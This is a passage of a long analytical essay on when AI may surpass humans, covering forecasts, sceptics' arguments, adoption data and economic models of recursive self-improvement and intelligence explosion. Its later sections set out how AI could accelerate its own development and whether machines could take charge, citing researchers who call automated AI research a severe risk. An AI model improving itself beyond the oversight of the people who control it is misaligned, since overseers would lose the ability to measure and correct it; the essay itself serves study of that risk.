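| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
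| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | July 2026 | AI smarter than humans | 2027–2036 |

### How far definitions explain the spread

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey and are 56 years apart, so the wording of the question clearly affects the answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that some respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one occupation. Specialists also misread the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats full automation as requiring economic deployment, although AI Impacts had told respondents to consider only what was feasible. When Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey and combined the answers about tasks and occupations, he got a median of 2073, but almost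 nobody quotes that date.

Looser definitions tend to give earlier dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical human. The median respondent expected the odds of such machines to reach 50% between 2040 and 2050, a decade or two earlier than the date researchers gave in 2016 for machines that could do every task. The October 2026 Cybernews poll, reported by Playtech, asked only about a wide range of intellectual tasks, and 66% of the 103 researchers thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% held both views.

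Different definitions can't fully explain the gap between the two forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as people, so it should be easier to meet than AI Impacts's, which requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people. Yet the Institute's experts, who answered more than a year after AI Impacts's, gave a later date. A stricter standard of quality may explain some of the difference, but the two groups probably also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

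### How earlier forecasts have fared

The founders of AI were far too optimistic. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) begins its case studies with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on machine language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but none had been built by then.

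Recent surveys have given dates that were too late for some tasks. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution more than two decades before the date that researchers surveyed in 2023 had given for such problems. The dates for every task have also moved earlier in each new round of the AI Impacts survey. If respondents had been using all the available evidence, a revision should have been about as likely to go later as earlier. Three revisions are too few to prove a bias, and the respondents change from round to round. But the revisions and the Navier–Stokes result together suggest that 2042 is more likely to be too late than too early for desk work. The 2042 date also covers physical work, where there has been no similar run of early successes.

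## The case that present methods will stall or spread slowly

Despite the rapid progress of 2026, some researchers think today's methods lack something that general intelligence needs, so progress will stall however much companies spend. Others expect AI to keep improving but think people will need decades to reorganise work around it. A machine that learned a new trade in a week would be strong evidence against the first view, but employers might still take twenty years to make good use of it.

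### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is that text carries too little information. In 2024 he estimated that a large model trains on about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he put the flow through the optic nerves at 20 million bytes a second:

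$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2 \times 10^{7}) \approx 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

By this count, the child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the model. But raw bytes overstate the difference, because each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before. People born blind also develop normal intelligence.

LeCun gave an example in a podcast interview in January 2022. If you push a table, an object sitting on it moves too. He said no text explains this, so even a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 would never learn it. About a year later, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering questions like this one about the table. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than he expected, though answering such questions is much easier than performing physical tasks.

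He has also argued that errors compound over a long answer, as they do over a job of many steps. With a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token, a 10,000-token answer would almost never be correct. But models now solve harder problems by writing far longer chains of reasoning than that, which works because they can often recover from a mistake.

In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposed instead a system that learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. Developers hide part of a video and train a network to predict an abstract summary of the hidden part, not its individual pixels. The network can ignore unpredictable details, such as the flutter of each leaf on a tree. To act, the system predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the one that best meets its goal.

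Meta tried this with V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That's a good result from so little robot data, but nobody has shown that the method can also produce the kind of reasoning language models can already do. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds such systems. His doubts about text have held up best in robotics, where there is still little evidence of competence.

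### Marcus on rules and reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has worried since the 1990s that neural networks don't learn the rules behind their examples. In one experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. A person who saw those examples would expect the copy of 1111 to be 1111. The network gave 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in its examples.

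In a March 2022 article called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that larger networks wouldn't fix deep learning's unreliability, and that developers should combine networks with explicit symbolic rules. GPT-4 came out a year later, and models have improved enormously since. The title's claim has therefore held up badly, though his complaint about reliability has held up much better.

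Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives some of the best evidence for this view. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, an employer can give it only those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task, someone has to check everything it does. Most tests give both agents the same score. Narayanan (2026), in a July talk titled *What will be left for us to work on?*, reports that his team measured consistency separately, along with whether agents handled small changes, detected their own failures, and failed in ways that people could repair. Over about two years of models from three leading companies, ending before Astra, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

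Marcus can also claim some credit for recommending systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Agents now write and run ordinary programs, and the Lean proofs of 2026 rely on exact symbolic checking. But neural networks wrote much of that code, and his early work gave little reason to expect them to do it so well.

In May 2022 he listed five things he predicted AI wouldn't be able to do by 2029. One was to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. That prediction now looks shaky, although AI would have to handle any published proof to refute it. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and robots in 2025 were still far from doing this.

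### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used the example of learning the saxophone to explain the problem of continual learning. A child learns the saxophone by blowing, hearing the result and adjusting. Nobody would learn to play if each pupil left after one attempt and the teacher wrote better instructions for the next pupil, who had never touched the instrument. People improve a language model's work in much the same way, by rewriting its instructions, because its weights stay fixed between training runs.

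Retraining the model after every job isn't an easy solution, because new training can erase what the model learned before. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. After the second round, it could no longer add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and developers of large models still have to guard against it.

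Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as people do. Since then, developers have mostly improved agents' memory instead. This can help a great deal, as when Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the harness that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. But those games are short, and none of the major tests measures whether an agent gets better at a job over six months, as a new employee does.

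Language models also need far more examples than people do. Children hear perhaps 100 million words by their early teens, while Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. If models depend this heavily on data, progress should slow as the text runs out. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would exhaust the supply of public text between 2026 and 2032. Progress has shown little sign of slowing so far, probably because reinforcement learning lets models improve without new human text. Inefficient learning could still seriously limit models in fields such as drug trials, where examples are scarce and new ones are expensive.

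### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Narayanan therefore expects AI to remain much better at such tasks than at others, and he considers creativity the clearest example of something no program can check. METR's finding that models couldn't design a useful test of AI fits this prediction. The steep rise in GDPval scores fits it less well, because professionals rather than programs judge the office documents that models produce for that test. Training evidently carries over to work that an expert can judge quickly.

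Narayanan also said in July 2026 that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, with possible exceptions such as Erdős problems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution two months later, and the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed. If these hold up, they will be hard to reconcile with his view, unless mathematicians find that the proofs contain only routine ideas. But neither would be much evidence that AI can choose a research programme or a company strategy well, because a computer can check a finished proof, while it may take ten years to find out who was right about a programme or strategy.

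### AI as normal technology

Narayanan's better-known argument doesn't depend on any of these limits. In April 2025 he and Sayash Kapoor, also at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI to electricity. By "normal" they don't mean trivial. They expect AI to transform society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but over decades. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises their central distinction as one between AI methods, applications and adoption, which proceed at different speeds. Narayanan now divides adoption into two stages, which makes four:

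1. Researchers improve the models. This is fast because they can test new ideas on a computer.
2. Companies turn models into products. Programmers needed coding agents before they could get much out of language models.
3. Early users find out what the products are good for, partly through mistakes.
4. Organisations change their structure, training and rules to suit the technology.

The last stage, reorganising work around the new technology, is the slowest. Factories once ran on a single large steam engine, which drove every machine through belts and shafts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric generator gained little. The large gains came from rearranging the whole factory around the assembly line. This required new layouts, training and labour laws, and took about 40 years. Narayanan thinks this stage has barely begun for AI, even in software. AI also faces physical delays.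 A model might design a drug in an afternoon, but testing it on patients often takes 10 to 15 years.

Demonstrations can make the early stages look more complete than they are. In May 2026 Google said its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google released neither the prompt nor the code, and that it didn't check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. They accept that agents can now work for very long periods without getting stuck, but that alone doesn't give anyone a useful product.

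Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes power as the crucial variable in their account of risk. A simple program that controls a city's electricity has far more power than a brilliant model that can only send text to an analyst. Power depends on money, access and permission, which people can withhold. If so, machines wouldn't take charge just by becoming more intelligent than people.

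The argument about slow adoption doesn't apply to everyone. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adapt. They were replying to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. Thompson accepts their account of slow effects on work but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because new abilities emerge that even developers don't foresee.

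### What adoption has achieved so far

Surveys of firms fit the slow view reasonably well. In a US Census Bureau survey, 3.7% of firms said in September 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services, and just under 10% said so in August 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to around 18%. The survey counts a firm where one clerk uses a chatbot the same as a firm rebuilt around AI. Narayanan suggests a more informative measure, the share of working hours in which people use AI, in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank.

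Profits have changed less than usage. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, but only 39% reported any effect on earnings, usually a small one. These figures are managers' own estimates and predate the agents of 2026.

Software companies have had those agents longer than most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (packages of code changes that the company has accepted). Average pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

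Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when developers first used AI and rose further as they gained experience, which supports the idea that adaptation takes time. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it wasn't statistically significant.

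The company didn't assign the tools at random, and the most productive developers adopted them early. Two statistical methods designed for staggered adoption gave much smaller estimates, about 14% to 18%, and neither was significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers describe their figures as an upper bound for the industry because the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending.

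*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared AI users with similar developers before and after adoption. Coding activity rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers added interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But MIT Sloan reports that finished releases rose by only 30%. For interactive tools, Quartz (2026) reports that lines of code rose by 741% and releases by 20%. The paper also found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

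They explain this by the weakest link in the chain. Their estimate of how easily AI can stand in for human effort, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, means the two are poor substitutes. Suppose AI work *A* and human work *H* both start at 1 and matter equally. Economists would then write output as:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling *A* raises output by 21%, but multiplying it by eight, or even making it infinite, raises output by only 26%. Human work limits the gain, and the limit depends on how much of the work needs people. If human work had a weight of one-tenth instead of a half, unlimited AI would more than double output. The potential gain therefore depends mainly on whether AI will take over the remaining human tasks.

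Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) think AI mostly won't replace software engineers. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, they divide software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. Narayanan estimates that writing is perhaps a third of the work. If AI made the writing instant but changed nothing else, engineers could produce at most 1.5 times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models won't remove the other two parts, because people will keep choosing goals and can insist through law and custom that someone remains accountable.

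The company that He and colleagues studied raises a problem for this argument. Its reviewers couldn't keep up with the extra code, so it handed much of the checking to machines. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversals and quick repairs didn't become more common, though these are crude measures that could miss security flaws or code that nobody understands. Human attention was the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but managers under pressure to meet a target automated part of the delivery work within months.

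Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a post on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects wouldn't make AI a normal technology. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI, and doubts that such an AI resembles any earlier technology. A reader of the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, notes that AI companies have increased their revenue faster than almost any companies before them, which suggests that adoption may be quicker than the pair expect. But firms can pay for a tool for years before they reorganise around it.

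### What would be left of the claim

If LeCun or Marcus is right, machines will surpass humans later and by different methods. Neither thinks human-level AI is impossible, so their arguments count much more against the 2029 date than against the prediction itself.

Without continual learning, AI could still beat people at stable, well-defined tasks but fall short at jobs that change every month. Many working hours go to such jobs, so AI might never outperform people at "most tasks" unless it can learn continually, however well it does in examinations.

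Narayanan and Kapoor's argument barely affects the claim that AI will surpass humans, because machines could become able to do most tasks long before anyone lets them. It mainly affects replacement, which would be slow enough for people to steer and might not extend to the decisions they choose to keep. It also makes merging less urgent, since people who control what machines may do don't need to merge with them to keep up. But Narayanan thinks the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.

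## The argument that AI will rapidly improve itself

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement, whether AI does a little of the research or all of it. For it to become an intelligence explosion, each improvement would have to contribute so much to the next, and so quickly, that machine intelligence kept growing rapidly until it was far beyond ours.

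### From human-level AI to superintelligence

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines than people can. Chalmers broke the route into steps in 2010:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which he describes as AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

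Each step carries the condition "absent defeaters". By "soon after" Chalmers means within decades, so his conclusion doesn't require a sudden explosion.

He argues that human-level AI will lead to greater-than-human AI because people will probably create human-level AI by a method they can extend. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method to get a vastly cleverer child. A company that has trained a model to the human level can improve the training program or run it for longer. Chess programs passed the best human players and kept improving, as we would expect from this argument.

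The step to superintelligence needs a stronger assumption, that a rise in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. Suppose we can put numbers on intelligence, and each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 73 generations, the latest machine is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first. But if each percentage gain is nine-tenths as large as the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), the machines never reach three times the original level.

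### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) focuses on this assumption. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. But he gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence would then keep growing fast through several orders of magnitude.

In one model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just over ten months later, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth so often levels off. In a famous model from 1960, extending the growth of the world's population gave an infinite number of people by 2026.

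Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the last ones are deep and wary. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Machines might be better researchers than people, but they would also find new ideas harder to come by as the easier ones were used up.

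His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. His fourth is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware improves. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

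This last argument depends heavily on the choice of scale, because a linear rise in a chess rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The points about bottlenecks and physical limits are stronger, but they show only that growth must eventually slow. Transistor counts grew 33-million-fold before the limits that Thorstad describes became serious, and a much smaller increase in intelligence might put AI far ahead of people.

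Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by arguing that Alan Turing's design ability was only somewhat above average, yet he helped create the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

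Bostrom's argument uses a ratio. The speed at which intelligence grows equals the design effort that goes into AI, divided by the difficulty of improving it further:

$$\text{speed of growth} = \frac{\text{design effort}}{\text{difficulty}}$$

In Bostrom's fastest case, effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence *I*, because the AI does the work, and difficulty falls as 1/*I*. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to *I*<sup>2</sup>, which leads to infinity in a finite time. Bostrom justifies the falling difficulty by supposing that AI's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, since the research needed to keep Moore's law going grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that improvement was getting harder.

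He is right that Bostrom's assumption of constant effort is false. However, the 18-fold increase is in the effort needed for each doubling, and a late doubling adds far more transistors than an early one. The effort per added transistor fell sharply, so these figures don't show that the feedback must be weak.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet raised a different problem in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that achievement depends on tools, opportunities and other people's knowledge as well as on the brain, which is why many people with very high IQs never do anything remarkable. No individual has designed a mind greater than a human one, and Chollet expected that if one is ever built, it will be the work of a whole civilisation over generations. He added that science already improves itself, since it produces the instruments and software that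 scientists use. Yet he judged that it had advanced at a roughly steady pace even though the number of researchers grew exponentially.

The first part of this objection is weaker against today's AI companies than against a single isolated machine, because a company can run thousands of agents with access to published research and large computing clusters. The comparison with science is better evidence that ideas get harder to find. But more efficient AI software, unlike a better microscope, can create more researchers by running more AI on the same chips. The history of science may therefore understate how strong this feedback could be.

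### How fast growth can survive diminishing returns

Economists have a simple way to compare these two effects. Let *A* be AI's capability, *t* be time, and *k* be a constant that sets the overall pace:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The exponent *r* says how strongly present capability affects further progress. When *r* is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is slower than exponential. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate of improvement, and capability reaches infinity at a definite date. If *A* starts at 1, that happens after

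$$t^* = \frac{1}{k(r-1)}$$

Suppose *k* is 0.5 a year. Small changes in *r* then make an enormous difference:

| Exponent *r* | Kind of growth | Capability after 2 years | Capability after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | Faster than linear, slower than exponential | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | Infinite in finite time | 4 | Infinite |

Hardly anyone who uses this equation thinks AI's capability will become infinite. As Ord explains, they expect the equation to fail before that date, but it could still fit well while capability grows by several orders of magnitude.

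The exponent comes from two more basic quantities. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in which *L* is the number of researchers:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher, and λ measures how well people can do research in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers increases progress by only about 52%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, the exponent on *A* is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

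AI changes this because it can supply the researchers. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI can do research as well as people. A company with a fixed amount of computing power, *C*, can then run *C* × *A* researchers. Putting this in place of *L* gives:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

The exponent in Ord's equation is therefore *r* = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. So growth can accelerate even though ideas keep getting harder to find, as long as the growing number of AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty.

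In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use *r* for a different quantity, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. In Jones's model, this is λ/β. Its threshold is also 1, since λ/β is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but the values differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, Ord's exponent is 1.2 and Eth and Davidson's *r* is 1.5.

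By Thorstad's own figures, chips doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives a value of about five for Eth and Davidson's *r*, far above the threshold, even though chip research is a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Growth in chips stayed exponential because faster chips didn't produce more chip designers. The calculation leaves out factories and money, so it doesn't mean that chips would now improve explosively if AI designed them.

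The model is also limited in that its researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, because *A* measures efficiency. Ord suggests the model may therefore give a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But he warns that even unlimited computing power might not produce ability in fields where nobody has a clear way to score the work.

### The time that each round takes

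The equation treats improvement as continuous, but companies improve AI in rounds. They test ideas, train a new model and use it in the next round. Ord's main result, from August 2026, concerns the generation time, the length of one round.

If every round takes six months, a decade contains only 20 rounds. Each adds a finite amount, so capability at the end of the decade is finite, however large the gains. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum. Reaching infinity by a fixed date requires infinitely many rounds before it, and the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to fit them all in. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

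- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- Capability grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

Whether a self-improving system reaches infinite capability in a finite time depends far more on how quickly the rounds of improvement shorten than on how much it gains in each. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their lengths approach zero but their total grows without limit, so even a system that squares its capability every round never reaches infinity in a finite time. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total is finite, and even a system that adds one unit of capability per round reaches infinity.

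Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 3 years and 9 months, and computers are then 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth, and at the end of the fifth year they are 512 times as fast as at the start.

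Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that each round of improvement takes. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and finding a better way to train a model takes months. Improving the software around a model can take seconds, but this affects only a small part of AI development, so the gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself didn't change.

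Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would eventually overtake any exponential curve but remain finite at every date. Accelerating progress therefore does not by itself show that a mathematical singularity is coming.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the feedback with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. The number compares how much an improvement raises research productivity with how much harder further progress becomes. The effects of an improvement grow from round to round if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If it is 1.5 and each round takes six months, the effects can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year (1.5 × 1.5), however much computing power a company buys.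 More spending can speed up progress without changing the number, so rapid progress alone is not evidence of self-amplification.

Companies also learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain the growth alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

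### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to estimate the strength of this feedback. It asks whether AI could keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers, training computing or other outside inputs. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration, a weaker condition than growth to infinity. In September 2026 it estimated that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough for this, though it seemed to be strengthening.

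Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past trends, making software about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by roughly 6.5 points. They also assume that efficiency grows in step with research effort, because both have roughly tripled each year. This assumption is equivalent to setting Eth and Davidson's *r* to 1.

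The feedback then sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises effective research effort by about 15%. At that rate, a gain of 6.5 points would multiply research effort by roughly 2.7. This would make the software about 2.7 times as efficient again, and the cycle could repeat.

To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. If AI had no effect on their productivity in February 2025, each point corresponds to a 9% gain in productivity, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. A 15% gain per point would have required staff to become about nine times as productive.

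The result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold productivity estimate is very likely too high.

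In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The average since February 2025 may also hide a recent rise. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a one-point gain on the index may help them more now than at the start of the period.

Several things could weaken the feedback again. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for work other than final training runs. Some software improvements help only in very large models, so they may not be usable until more chips are available. Others are limited in how much they can help. For example, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed. With such limits, AI could improve rapidly for a while,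 then slow down once it has used up the easy improvements.

Cunningham and colleagues also say that AI might become much better at optimising AI software without improving as quickly at teaching, management or medicine. They think an acceleration confined to work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one across all kinds of work.

### What AI contributes to AI research

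The best evidence comes from inside the companies, which have an interest in how it looks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports large changes in what Claude does there:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Counts lines of code, not their value |
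| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | About 3-fold (May 2025) | About 52-fold (April 2026) | People fixed the goal and the score in advance |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | Another Claude model judged success |
| Claude's next step in a research session beat the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Covers only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

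A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program four times as fast, so Claude is clearly better than people at this kind of optimisation. The figures on research judgement are much weaker. When Anthropic repeated the test using moments when the researcher had already chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time.

Claude has also carried out a research project with little help. Anthropic asked several Claude agents to find out how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer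 cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses.

The fourfold gain in productivity is the median answer from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much time the tools save them.

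Results on other parts of the work are more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but have low pass rates on complex debugging problems.

Judgement is harder to measure, and the two studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggest different conclusions. *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that AI's ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both taste (the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) and execution. The weakness in execution matters because a promising idea isn't much use if the agent can't carry it out well, though four attempts are a small sample.

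The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are improving the process that creates them, but expects much of the gain to be lost. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that agents are good at improving a single score, while building a leading model requires balancing many goals. A change that improves a model's mathematics may worsen its writing. He also doubts that companies can make good use of thousands of similar agents. A researcher may gain a lot from directing three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and agents based on the same model tend to propose similar ideas.

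Lambert and Anthropic mostly disagree about how much good judgement AI research needs. Lambert thinks the best researchers are valuable for their intuition and ability to manage complexity. Anthropic says most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On that view, a company could speed up considerably even if people still chose every direction, because each researcher would steer much more work. Lambert's limit of a few useful agents per person would also matter less if agents learned to direct other agents well. The evidence so far favours Anthropic on experiments with a fixed goal, but Lambert's doubts about judgement are still reasonable.

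AI researchers take the possibility seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample probably leans towards people who already found the subject important, since the interviewers invited 182 people and recruited ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use, which would make AI's self-improvement harder for outsiders to measure.

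### A large speed-up without an explosion

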